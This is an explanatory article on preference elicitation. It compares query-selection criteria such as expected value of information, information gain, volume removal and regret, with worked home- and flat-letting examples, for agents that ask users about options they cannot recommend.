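# Learning a user's preferences by asking about options the agent cannot carry out

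## What does it mean to ask about options the agent cannot carry out?

Preference elicitation is the practice of learning what someone wants by asking her questions, usually so that someone else can decide well for her. In computer science, the decision-maker is an *agent*, a program that recommends an option to its user or carries one out for her. A shopping site that asks about budget and screen size before listing laptops is using a simple form of preference elicitation. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, see a growing need for such methods because programs have begun to act for their users instead of only making suggestions.

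Usually the agent can ask the user to choose between things it might recommend, such as two laptops, but sometimes it can't. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, describes an agent that has to find a home in Boston for a user who is moving from Chicago. She has no feel for crime rates or train lines in Boston, so a choice between two Boston homes may mean little to her, but she understands the same factors well in Chicago. The agent can therefore ask her to choose between Chicago homes, none of which it will recommend, and use her answers to pick one in Boston.

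### The decision problem

An option is *askable* if the agent may ask the user about it, and *executable* (Cohn's word is "doable") if the agent can recommend it or carry it out. The set of askable options is $\mathcal{A}$, and the set of executable options is $\mathcal{E}$. In the example, $\mathcal{A}$ contains Chicago homes and $\mathcal{E}$ contains Boston homes.

The user has a *utility function*, a rule that gives each option a number for how much she values it. The agent does not know this function, but it starts with a *prior*, a probability for each utility function she might have. It then asks a *query*, a question with a fixed number $k$ of possible answers, most often "which of these $k$ options do you prefer?". If all the options in such a query are executable, it is a *decision query*. A *response model* gives the probability of each answer for each utility function the user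 might have. After the answer, the agent revises its probabilities and makes one final decision, choosing the executable option with the highest average utility under the revised probabilities. A good query improves this decision, and the average improvement over the possible answers is the query's expected value of information (EVOI).

The agent's one final decision can cover a lot of behavior. In a thesis on how to pick the best of the permitted queries, Cohn counts a whole *policy* as a single option. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation that may come up, so a robot that will work for an hour still makes only one choice in this sense. The agent can also ask more than one question. In the loop that Viappiani and Boutilier describe, a recommender asks a question, updates on the reply and asks again, until its remaining uncertainty is small or the user has settled on something.

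All this assumes that the utility function behind her answers about $\mathcal{A}$ also determines how much she values the options in $\mathcal{E}$.

### Utility as a sum over features

Suppose the agent learned only how much she values one particular home in Chicago. That number alone would be useless in Boston. To carry it over, the agent needs a description of homes by their *features* (rent, distance from a station, and so on) and the assumption that she values a home for its features. In the simplest version, utility is a weighted sum:

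$$u(x;w)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

Here $\phi_i(x)$ is how much option $x$ has of feature $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is how much the user cares about that feature. The agent can look up the features but has to learn the weights, so a "utility function" is now a list of weights $w$.

*Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (Boutilier, 2009) illustrates this with cars. One buyer's utility gives colour a weight of 0.3, doors 0.2 and power 0.5, and on the colour scale cherry red scores 1.0, metallic blue 0.7 and grey 0. Changing any car from grey to cherry red adds 0.3 to its value for this buyer. If a buyer's weights are unknown, we can ask whether she prefers a red two-door car with 280 horsepower to a blue one that is otherwise identical. Doors and power contribute the same amount to both sides and cancel, so her answer depends only on colour. It therefore also applies to four-door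 cars, and would do so even if no manufacturer had ever built a red two-door car with 280 horsepower.

Real preferences don't always add up this way. Boutilier himself calls additive models unrealistic, though he also thinks the methods for properly eliciting richer ones are overkill. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) mention a diner who wants a late table at one restaurant and an early table at another. The value she places on "late" depends on the restaurant, so an agent that learned it at one would misjudge her preference at the other. But the utility function doesn't have to be a sum. Viappiani and Boutilier's main results allow almost any form (a product of features, say), provided that the agent knows the form and lacks only the parameters.

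The user may also have no settled weights for the agent to find. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge work in behavioural economics which suggests that people construct some of their preferences while deciding. They reply that a recommender still has to uncover those preferences, wherever they came from. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help users construct preferences as well as elicit them, and its model tracks which features of an item the user has formed an opinion about. Even that model treats opinions as permanent once formed, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification. Fixed weights are probably a fair approximation for rent or commuting time, which most people have had to think about, but less reliable for a feature that the user first considers when the agent raises it.

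### Beliefs and answers

The agent starts with prior probabilities $p(w)$. It asks query $q$ and hears response $r$. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

$$p(w\mid r)=\frac{P(r\mid q,w)\,p(w)}{\sum_{w'}P(r\mid q,w')\,p(w')}$$

(If the weights are continuous, an integral replaces the sum.) The rule raises the probability of weights under which the answer was likely and lowers the probability of the rest. The query enters the formula only through the response model, $P(r\mid q,w)$, and Cohn points out that this term completely determines what the agent can learn by asking. Nothing in the term refers to whether the agent can carry out the options in the query. If a question about Chicago homes and a question about Boston homes had the same response probabilities for every $w$, the agent would learn the same thing from either.

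The simplest response model is *noiseless*: the user always names the option that is best for her. If $S$ is the set of options in the query, then, ties aside,

$$P(x\mid S,w)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } u(x;w)>u(y;w) \text{ for every other } y \text{ in } S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under this model, a choice from $k$ options gives the agent $k-1$ inequalities, one for each option the user passed over, and the agent discards every $w$ that violates any of them. This is efficient, but if the user misreads even one question, the agent may permanently discard her true weights.

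The *logistic* model lets her make mistakes, and makes them rarer as the stakes grow:

$$P(x\mid S,w)=\frac{e^{\beta u(x;w)}}{\sum_{y\in S}e^{\beta u(y;w)}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliable she is. At $\beta=0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the model approaches the noiseless model. With two options, only the difference in their utilities matters. If $\beta=1$ and she values a red car 2 points above a blue one, she picks red with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.88.

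Suppose the agent gives probability 0.2 to a utility function on which red beats blue by 2 points and 0.8 to one on which blue beats red by 2. The user picks red. Under the noiseless model, the agent is now certain that she prefers red. Under the logistic model with $\beta=1$, the probability that she prefers red is $0.88\times0.2$ divided by $0.88\times0.2+0.12\times0.8$, or about 0.65. The agent now considers it more likely that she prefers red, but it would be sensible to ask again if much depended on colour.

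Viappiani and Boutilier also consider a constant-noise model, in which the user is equally likely to answer wrongly however far apart the options are in utility. Some methods don't use probabilities. The agent keeps the set of weights that fit the answers so far and picks the option with the smallest worst-case *regret* over that set, where regret is the utility the user loses by not getting her best option. The agent doesn't need a prior, but according to Viappiani and Boutilier, the main limitation of this approach is that it has no natural way to handle noisy answers.

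### How the two sets can relate

*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) addresses the general problem of how a program can learn a function on one set, the target space, when it can sample only from another, the sample space. Such learning is *transductive*, meaning that the items measured differ from the items the conclusion is about. Earlier work on programs that choose their own data mostly assumed that the two sets were the same.

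*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest catalogue of cases for preferences. The agent gets a noisy score for each option it probes, rather than a choice as in the queries above, but the utility is again a weighted sum of features. The paper studies how many probes the agent needs to identify the best item with high confidence. In the easy case, the agent can probe everything it might recommend. For example, a music service can test whether a listener likes a song by adding it to her playlist.

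Often, though, the options the agent can ask about are only some of the ones it can carry out. Fiez and colleagues imagine a bar with hundreds of whiskies, priced from a few dollars to hundreds of dollars a shot. The bartender wants to recommend an expensive whisky that suits the customer, but he can't pour her a dozen expensive ones to find it. So he has her taste affordable whiskies and uses the results to infer which of the others she would like.

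Drug discovery can turn this around, so that the executable options are only some of the askable ones. Doctors may give patients only the compounds and doses that regulators have approved, while a laboratory can test unsafe ones too. Fiez and colleagues suggest that testing unsafe doses may be worthwhile, since they can carry more information about the weights and so help to predict which safe dose works best. (There is no user with preferences here. The unknown weights describe how a disease responds, but the mathematics is the same.)

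The options the agent can ask about and the options it can carry out may also have nothing in common. A home buyer can answer questions about single attributes, such as school quality or the distance to work, and the agent can add up the answers to score each house. Nobody could buy an attribute by itself. Formally, the agent treats each attribute as a fictitious option with only that feature, and every real house is a combination of these options. The Chicago and Boston homes are also disjoint sets, but in that example the agent asks about complete homes.

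Finally, the sets can partly overlap, as is probably usual for a letting agency. The agency can both show and let some flats, it can describe others that tenants have just taken, and still others will be free next month but nobody can view them yet.

### Why the two sets come apart

Danger and cost are the obvious limits, and they can restrict either what the agent can ask about or what it can carry out, depending on what asking involves. When the agent learns by having the user *try* things, as in the whisky bar, price limits what it can ask about. When asking involves only talk, or a test at a safe distance, danger and cost limit what the agent can carry out. For example, a laboratory can expose cells in a dish to a dose that would harm a patient, and a household robot can ask its owner whether she would mind a broken vase without breaking one.

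Complexity is another reason to ask about options the agent cannot carry out. Cohn notes that some of the options it can carry out, policies in particular, are too complex to communicate, and that others would be too hard for the user to compare. A robot's policy may cover thousands of situations, too many for its owner to read two policies side by side. A similar problem arises whenever the user cares about results and the agent chooses the means. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a camera buyer may have no view on technical specifications but knows whether she wants to photograph holidays or her children's football matches. It can be more natural to ask her about the pictures and let the agent work out which camera takes them.

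Availability can also make the options an agent asks about differ from those it can carry out. In another of Cohn's examples, the agent can show the user only four of the six homes it might recommend. A manufacturer deciding what to build has to ask about designs because the products may not exist yet. Some options may also be unfamiliar to the user. Fiez and colleagues describe a book recommender that asks about well-known best-sellers, although its goal is to recommend more esoteric titles.

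The last reason is a change of *domain*, meaning a kind of decision with its own options and features. Moving from Chicago homes to Boston homes hardly counts, since the same features describe both. Using ratings in one category of item as evidence about another is a bigger step. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2025) deals with users about whom a recommender has no data. It proposes that a system that will recommend music tracks may do better to ask for ratings in other categories first, if those ratings carry more information.

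Users sometimes prefer to talk about something other than the available items. *When and How to Ask* (2026) had participants pick the system replies they liked best in eight scenarios of a conversation with a recommender. Early on, when needs were vague, they mostly chose questions about attributes. As their wishes became more concrete, they chose questions about particular items more often than questions about attributes. These choices show which replies people like, and those may not be the replies that teach the agent most. Still, they suggest that asking only about executable items would poorly suit the start of a conversation.

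### Where the problem was first studied

Decision analysts, who help people and organisations think through hard choices, were asking about unavailable options long before recommender systems existed. One of their tools is the *standard gamble*. To find out how much a buyer values a mid-sized engine, the analyst asks whether she would rather have it for certain or take a gamble that gives her the best engine with probability $p$ and the worst with probability $1-p$. The value of $p$ at which she has no preference between the two is her utility for the mid-sized engine, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The analyst can only ask about this gamble, because no dealer sells cars that way.

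Market researchers do something similar in conjoint analysis, where they ask people to choose among product descriptions and use the answers to design a product. An early example in artificial intelligence is *A Constraint-Based Approach to Preference Elicitation and Decision Making*, published in 1997 by Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues. It describes a program that configures a system, such as a personal computer, for a user with unknown preferences. In Boutilier's later summary, the constraints apply to the parts that the program can configure, while the questions are about what the finished system does. Research on recommender systems took up elicitation on a larger scale. More recent work studies the problem for robots and software assistants that act step by step, where the unknown utility function scores states and actions and is called a *reward function*. Cohn, for instance, tested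 some of his methods on a simulated driving task in which the agent was unsure of the reward function and asked the user which action to take.

### Two flats to let and two already taken

In a small example, an agent has two flats to let. Flat A is quiet and flat B is near the user's work. With probability 0.8 she values quiet, in which case A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 4. Otherwise she values being near work, and A is worth 4 and B is worth 10. Independently, a garden would add 8 to the value of any flat for her with probability 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Neither flat has a garden.

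The agent can recommend only A or B, and it is not allowed to ask about either. It can ask whether she cares about gardens in general, or ask her to choose between P and R, two flats that other tenants have already taken. P is quiet and has a garden, while R is near her work and has no garden. The restriction is artificial, since a real letting agent would describe A and B, but it represents cases where danger or complexity prevents the agent from doing so.

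As a weighted sum, quiet and nearness have weights of 10 and 4 or else 4 and 10, and a garden has a weight of 8 or 0. That makes four possible utility functions:

| What she values | Probability | A | B | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, and gardens | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| Quiet, but not gardens | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Nearness, and gardens | 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Nearness, but not gardens | 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

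She answers without error, and she values P and R by the same rule she uses for A and B. The agent may ask her one of the two questions before it recommends a flat.

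## What makes a preference query informative?

Without asking anything, the agent would recommend flat A, which has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, compared with 5.2 for B. A question can help only if some answer would make the agent recommend B instead. Learning whether she likes gardens can't change the recommendation, because neither flat has one. Yet by the most common measure of information, the agent would learn more by asking about gardens than by asking which flat she prefers.

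### Expected value of information and information gain

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines EVOI in a form equivalent to

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,\max_{x\in\mathcal{E}}\mathbb{E}[u(x;w)\mid r]\;-\;\max_{x\in\mathcal{E}}\mathbb{E}[u(x;w)]$$

where $P(r\mid q)$ is the probability that the agent gives to answer $r$. The sum is the expected utility of the recommendation if the agent hears the answer first. From this it subtracts the expected utility of deciding now.

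The question "Do you want a garden?" has an EVOI of 0. She is equally likely to say yes or no, and either answer leaves the probability that she values quiet at 0.8. The agent still recommends A, and A's expected utility is still 8.8.

Now suppose the agent could ask "A or B?". She would name A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the agent would recommend the flat she named, which is worth 10 to her. The expected utility would rise from 8.8 to 10, so the EVOI is 1.2. Neither flat is ever worth more than 10 to her, so no question can have a higher EVOI. This includes the questions the agent is allowed to ask, such as the choice between P and R.

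Information gain leaves decisions out. It starts from the *entropy* of the agent's beliefs, which measures uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit):

$$H(w)=-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

The information gain of a query is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

$$\mathrm{IG}(q)=H(w)-\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,H(w\mid r)$$

The agent's beliefs about the four utility functions have an entropy of 1.72 bits. The garden question removes 1 bit, but "A or B?" removes only 0.72 bits because the agent is already fairly confident that the user would say A. An agent that maximised information gain would therefore ask about gardens, even though the answer would not change which flat it recommends.

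Whether a query is informative depends on the decision the agent has to make. The garden question distinguishes between utility functions, but the difference between them doesn't affect any choice the agent can make.

Psychologists who study how people look for information also recognize that the query that yields the most information may not be the most useful for making a decision. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Meder, Crupi and Nelson, 2022) gives an example in which a creature belongs to species A with probability 0.7 and otherwise to species B. You may look at either its eye or its claw before guessing the species. The claw yields 0.19 bits on average, and the eye yields 0.10. But whichever claw you see, A remains the more likely species, with a probability of either 51% or 95%. You therefore guess A every time and are right 70% of the time, the same as without looking. The eye usually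 tells you little, but in 11% of cases it makes species B 81% likely and you change your guess, which raises your overall accuracy to about 77%.

Another practical advantage of EVOI is that it is in the same units as utility, so the agent can compare it directly with the burden of answering, which it couldn't do with a measure in bits. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) suggests that a recommender stop asking once EVOI falls below the burden of the interaction. In our example, "A or B?" would be worth asking if the burden of answering were less than 1.2.

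### Volume removal and worst-case regret

Roboticists have often used a criterion called *volume removal*. The idea is to ask the question that eliminates the most candidate utility functions. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, apply it to a person who watches two possible trajectories of a robot (sequences of states and actions) and picks one. Their method chooses the query that maximises the amount removed by whichever answer removes less:

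$$\max_q\,\min_r\;\mathbb{E}_w\!\left[1-P(r\mid q,w)\right]$$

With noiseless answers, the quantity inside is the probability of the utility functions that the answer rules out. Either answer to the garden question rules out a probability of 0.5. The answer "A" rules out only 0.2, so this criterion also puts the garden question first. When answers are noiseless and there are only two, volume removal and information gain always rank questions in the same order. Both are highest when the agent thinks the two answers are equally likely.

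They come apart when answers are noisy. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that volume removal gives the highest possible score to a query that shows the user the same trajectory twice. She picks each copy with probability 0.5 whatever her utility function is, so the formula gives 0.5, the maximum for two answers. Of course, her choice teaches the agent nothing. Information gain handles this case correctly, which is easiest to see in an equivalent form of its definition:

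$$\mathrm{IG}(q)=H(r\mid q)-\mathbb{E}_w\!\left[H(r\mid q,w)\right]$$

Information gain is the agent's uncertainty about the user's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew her utility function, which comes only from noise in her answers. If a query offers two identical trajectories, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared information gain with volume removal on simulated users in four environments and on real users in three. Information gain led to faster learning, partly because people gave fewer wrong answers to the questions it selected.

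Volume removal has a guarantee. Bıyık and Sadigh cite a proof that choosing one query at a time, with $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many queries as the best adaptive strategy, removes at least $1-\epsilon$ of the volume that strategy would remove. To guarantee 90% of that volume, it needs about 2.3 times as many queries. Information gain has no known guarantee of this kind. But the guarantee isn't worth much when much of the volume concerns gardens. Volume removal also takes a fair amount of computation. Bıyık and Sadigh represent the agent's beliefs by 1,000 sampled weight vectors and search half a million candidate pairs of trajectories. They generate questions ten at a time so that the person doesn't have to wait for each one.

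Worst-case regret brings the decision back in. If $W$ is the set of weights that fit the answers so far, the agent's recommendation achieves

$$\min_{x\in\mathcal{E}}\;\max_{w\in W}\;\max_{y\in\mathcal{E}}\;\left[u(y;w)-u(x;w)\right]$$

It then looks for questions that will reduce this number. In the flats example, either recommendation could leave the user worse off by 6. Asking about gardens does not change that figure, while asking "A or B?" reduces it to 0.

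| Question | EVOI | Information gain | Least probability removed | Worst-case regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want a garden? | 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 6 |
| A or B? | 1.2 | 0.72 bits | 0.2 | 0 |

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) found the same split in problems too large to work by hand. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and five actions. The agent knew only a range for each of the 50 rewards, and it could ask whether a reward was at least the midpoint of its range.

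One method of choosing questions always halved the widest range of possible values for a reward. The other weighted each range by how often the agent would visit the state and take the action that earn that reward, either under its current policy or under the rival policy that would make it regret its choice most. The first method shrank the total width of the ranges to 15.6% of its original value. The second shrank it only to 67.8%, but it reduced regret faster and found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It never asked about most of the rewards, and it asked up to eight times about some that mattered. If all values in a range were equally likely, each question would yield exactly 1 bit, so the agent could not have used information gain to choose among the questions.

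A larger test simulated allocating computing resources between two servers. It had 900 combinations of state and action, and with the visit-weighted method the agent asked about 12% of them.

Choosing queries by regret can require a lot of computation. Regan and Boutilier could compute worst-case regret exactly only for small problems, although an approximation kept the average error well under 10%. The regret method in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) has a similar problem when the options are combinations of parts, because its basic form compares every pair of solutions before each question.

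Worst-case regret also does not depend on how likely the worst case is. If the probability that our user valued nearness were 0.001 instead of 0.2, "A or B?" would still cut worst-case regret from 6 to 0, but its EVOI would be only 0.006. An agent with a reasonable prior should probably not ask a question for so small a gain.

### Criteria aimed at the options the agent can carry out

EVOI and worst-case regret both require the agent to work out what it would do after each possible answer. For a robot, that may mean solving a new planning problem every time. Measuring only the uncertainty that affects the target options takes less computation.

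Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this by letting the designer choose a function $f(w,w')$ that measures how alike two reward functions are in their effects. The agent asks the query that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\sim p(\cdot\mid r)}\!\left[f(w,w')\right]$$

To judge how informative a query is, the agent simulates an answer, updates its beliefs, draws two reward functions at random from those beliefs, and checks how similar they are. Once all plausible reward functions are similar enough to one another, the agent has no reason to distinguish between them.

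In the flats example, let $f$ be 1 when two utility functions favour the same flat and 0 when they don't. Before the agent asks anything, two randomly drawn utility functions agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An answer to the garden question leaves this probability unchanged, while an answer to "A or B?" raises it to 1.

Computing the formula directly would require fresh samples for every possible answer to every candidate question. Ellis and colleagues avoid this by drawing one set of samples from the agent's current beliefs and weighting each pair by the probability of the answer given that pair. They also show that information gain is a special case, in which $f$ is the logarithm of the revised probability of $w$.

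Their experiments used three versions of $f$:

- how well one reward function predicts the choices that the other implies;
- whether the two give similar relative scores to a set of trajectories;
- EPIC distance, an existing measure that ignores differences between reward functions when these cannot change the best policy.

The choices and trajectories should come from the setting where the robot will work, even if all the questions are about a different setting. The method therefore suits an agent that can ask about different options from those it can carry out.

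Ellis and colleagues tested it on three such transfers. In a synthetic problem, the agent had to learn 15 weights, and ten of the features had a different distribution in the target domain. In a simulation of a robot feeding a patient, the agent asked about one make of arm to place the spoon correctly with another. In the last experiment, the agent asked about the quality of comments in a Reddit forum for veterinary advice, then had to judge comments in a Reddit philosophy forum.

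In all three, the targeted criteria did better than information gain on the paper's measures of alignment. The headline improvement of "up to 85%" is the best case. The users were simulated. The Reddit experiment used real comments, but its "views on writing quality" were 50 random sets of weights on features such as readability and sentiment, and each simulated user applied the same weights in both forums. The results are therefore good evidence that aiming questions at the target helps *if* preferences carry over, but they don't show whether real people's preferences do, such as whether someone who likes short, plain veterinary advice also likes short, plain philosophy.

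Bickford Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, offer a similar idea for machine learning in general. Their *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG) scores a question by how much its answer tells the agent about the answers to other questions, which the designer specifies. Written for preference queries, it is

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q_*}\!\left[I(r;r_*\mid q,q_*)\right]$$

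Here $q_*$ is a question drawn at random from the target set, $r_*$ is its answer, and $I$ is the mutual information between the two answers, which is the number of bits one gives about the other. The agent doesn't need to be able to ask $q_*$. If the target set contains only "A or B?", the garden question has an EPIG of 0, because knowing whether the user likes gardens doesn't help predict which flat she would choose. "A or B?" has an EPIG of 0.72 bits.

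*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), which described EPIG earlier, also examines a variant that starts with ordinary information gain and subtracts the information the question would still provide if the agent already knew all the target answers. The garden question's information gain is 1 bit and the subtraction removes all of it, so its score is zero.

A question can have high expected predictive information gain (EPIG) but low expected value of information (EVOI). If the user would barely notice the difference between two flats, learning to predict which one she prefers can provide almost a full bit of information but almost no utility. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that EPIG also ignores what a question would teach the agent about the settings that govern its whole model. This matters most at the beginning, when the agent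 may not know how far it can generalise from one option to another.

### Why uncertain decisions can reveal more

A question reveals nothing about a user's preferences if everyone would answer it the same way. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of an official who must decide whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test has come back negative, no official would order quarantine, so we learn nothing about this official's values from the decision. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials who weigh freedom of movement and public health differently will decide differently. Similarly, a jury's decision to convict reveals less about its values when the evidence is irrefutable than when it is circumstantial.

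In their model, $c$ is the cost of quarantining a healthy traveller and $1-c$ is the cost of releasing an infected one. An official who minimises expected cost orders quarantine whenever the probability of infection is at least $c$. Each decision therefore shows only whether $c$ lies above or below the probability in that case. To estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough to observe

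$$m\geq\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ describes how densely the cases cluster around the official's threshold. If the probabilities of infection are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $p_c=1$, and 74 decisions are enough to learn $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the figure is 738. If every case is certain, $p_c=0$ and no number of decisions will do. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this is a limit on any method of estimation, not just theirs.

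An observer has to wait for cases to arise, but an agent that asks questions can choose them. It could begin with a traveller who has a 50% chance of being infected and keep halving the range, so that four error-free answers would locate $c$ to within 0.05. A real user would need more questions, because errors are likely near the threshold. The standard gamble works for the same reason. Everyone prefers the best engine to the worst, but people differ in the gamble they would accept in place of a mid-sized one.

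The result relies on the person weighing costs by their probabilities, which Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge people may not do. It still holds for some kinds of poor decision-making, such as that of a doctor in a busy emergency room who might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which data she uses, the bound on the number of decisions is the same as before. If not, the observer needs further assumptions, and the number of decisions grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$.

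### Which criteria hold up in practice

Much of the mathematics above assumes that the agent can represent its uncertainty accurately, which is hard when the reward function is a neural network with thousands of weights. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık (2026) track uncertainty in only a small number of directions in which the weights can vary. They compared this method with four others on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking, maze navigation and twirling a pen with a robotic hand. Each method could ask 60 questions from a pool of 150,000, and a noisy model supplied the answers.

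They also compared three ways of choosing questions. Information gain worked best overall, followed by *disagreement*, which selects the question on which sampled reward functions differ most in their predicted answers, and then *entropy*, which selects the question whose answer is most uncertain. The weak result for entropy makes sense because it is the first term of the information-gain formula without the correction for noise. An agent that uses it will seek out questions that the user answers almost at random.

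Even information gain did not always beat random questions. In Zhou and Bıyık's significance tests, it clearly helped three of the five methods. For their own method, the advantage was too small to rule out chance ($p=0.077$), and for another method, dropout, random questions did slightly better on average. The paper's main text says all five methods did at least as well with information gain as with random questions, which is a generous reading of the dropout result.

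These tests mainly measured how well the learned reward function predicted further answers from the same pool. When Zhou and Bıyık used the reward functions to train policies, all the methods produced policies that performed about equally well. The differences in prediction may not have mattered much for an agent that has to make a decision.

Random choice is also a strong baseline when the learner is a large language model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on choices between pairs of its replies. The selection method looked for prompts on which the model was uncertain, then filtered the pairs of replies by the difference in their estimated reward. It had difficulty outperforming random selection. One plausible explanation is that a capable model already produces varied and relevant pairs, so a random sample is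 hard to improve on.

Some encouraging evidence supports selecting feedback by what it reveals about outcomes. *SynAct* (2026) reports that this approach beat random, entropy-based and success-based selection for language-model agents in eight settings. The comparison is fair, since only the selection rule varied within each setting, but it covers just two benchmarks and the feedback did not consist of preference queries. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) similarly weights information by its relevance to the policy, and its main test is an estimate of the policy's regret.

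None of these experiments tests EVOI itself. The best-supported conclusion is fairly narrow. An agent that measures uncertainty should discount noise and check that the questions it selects do better than random ones.

### The case for plain information gain

One reason to use information gain to learn preferences, despite the garden example, is that it takes less computation than EVOI. An agent with 100 sampled utility functions can compute the information gain of a two-answer question from 200 answer probabilities and a little arithmetic. To compute EVOI, it must also find the best executable option for each answer. This is trivial when the options are two flats, but when they are policies, the agent must plan again for every answer to every candidate question.

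The extra computation isn't always prohibitive. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* mentions an EVOI method that can handle hundreds of thousands of alternatives. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses a shortcut to choose which options to show the user. It builds each set one option at a time, scoring the set by the expected utility of the user's favourite option in it, a measure closely related to EVOI. If the user's answers are noiseless, this method is guaranteed to reach at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

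A better reason is that the agent may not know which decisions are coming. Suppose a third flat, C, comes on the market before the user signs a lease. It is near her work and has a garden. It is worth 12 to her if she values quiet and gardens, 4 if quiet but not gardens, 18 if nearness and gardens, and 10 if nearness but not gardens. Its expected utility is 9.2, so without further information the agent would now recommend C.

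If she says she wants a garden, C has an expected utility of 13.2 and the agent recommends it. If she says she doesn't, the agent goes back to A, at 8.8. The average is 11, so the garden question now has an EVOI of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for "A or B?". The garden question was worthless yesterday, but an agent that maximised information gain would already have asked it.

An agent with some idea of which flats might come on to the market can avoid both extremes by including possible future flats in the target set for EPIG, or by averaging EVOI over them. The garden question then scores higher the more likely those flats are to have gardens.

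EVOI can also miss useful questions if the agent calculates it for one question at a time, as agents usually do because planning a whole sequence takes so much computation. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) observes that two questions may be valuable together even when neither has any effect alone. Suppose one flat is certain to be worth 10 to the user, while another is worth 16 if she wants both a garden and a short commute, and 0 otherwise. She has each wish with an independent probability of 0.5, so the second flat has an expected utility of 4. A yes to either question alone raises this to 8, which is still less than 10. One-step EVOI therefore gives both questions a score of 0, and the agent asks neither. If it asked both, it would have a 25% chance of finding that the second flat was worth 16, for an average gain of 1.5. Each question has an information gain of one bit, so an agent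 that chose questions by information gain would ask both.

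## Does an agent ever gain by asking about options it cannot carry out?

When flat C came on to the market, asking about gardens had a higher EVOI (1.8) than asking "A or B?" (1.6), but asking "A or C?", which compares two flats the agent could recommend, had the highest EVOI of the three (2.4). There is a general reason why some question about options the agent can carry out does at least as well as a question about something else.

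*Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (Cohn, Singh and Durfee, 2014) proves that no query with $k$ answers has a higher EVOI than the best decision query with $k$ options. An agent that can ask only one question therefore gains nothing by asking about options it cannot carry out, as long as it may show the user any set of executable options and she chooses among them without error.

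A comparison of questions with and without options the agent cannot carry out has to fix the number of answers the user can choose from. Without that limit, the best question would be "Which of all the available options is best for you?", and the user might have to search through thousands of options, which is the agent's job.

### How the proof works

Suppose a query $q$ has $k$ possible answers, whether it is about gardens, homes in another city or anything else. For each answer $j$, let $x_j$ be the executable option the agent would pick after hearing it. Instead of asking $q$, the agent can ask the user to choose among $x_1,\dots,x_k$.

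If her utility function is $w$, the original question gets her option $x_j$ with probability $P(j\mid q,w)$. What she gets on average is therefore a weighted average of the utilities of $x_1,\dots,x_k$, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. With the new question she names the option that is best for her, and the agent can give it to her. Averaging over the utility functions she might have,

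$$\sum_w p(w)\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(j\mid q,w)\,u(x_j;w)\;\le\;\sum_w p(w)\,\max_j u(x_j;w)$$

The left side is the expected utility of the decision after the original question. The right side is the least that the agent can expect after the new one. (It may do better still, if her answer points to an executable option that wasn't in the question.)

In the flats example, "yes" to the garden question leads to C and "no" leads to A, so the new question is "A or C?". The two questions lead to different flats for a user who values nearness but not gardens. She says no to the garden question and gets A, which is worth 4 to her. Asked the new question, she picks C, which is worth 10. Such a user has a probability of 0.1, so the new question is worth 0.6 more on average.

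The argument holds even if utility is not a weighted sum. It also holds when the agent is unsure about facts rather than preferences, such as what a road will be like in winter, as long as the user can say which decision is best.

### The best shortlist is also the best question

Viappiani and Boutilier proved a closely related result for recommender systems that show a shortlist. If the user's answers are error-free, the best set of $k$ options to recommend is also the best set of $k$ options to ask about. The system therefore does not have to choose between showing items the user will probably like and showing items that reveal something about her.

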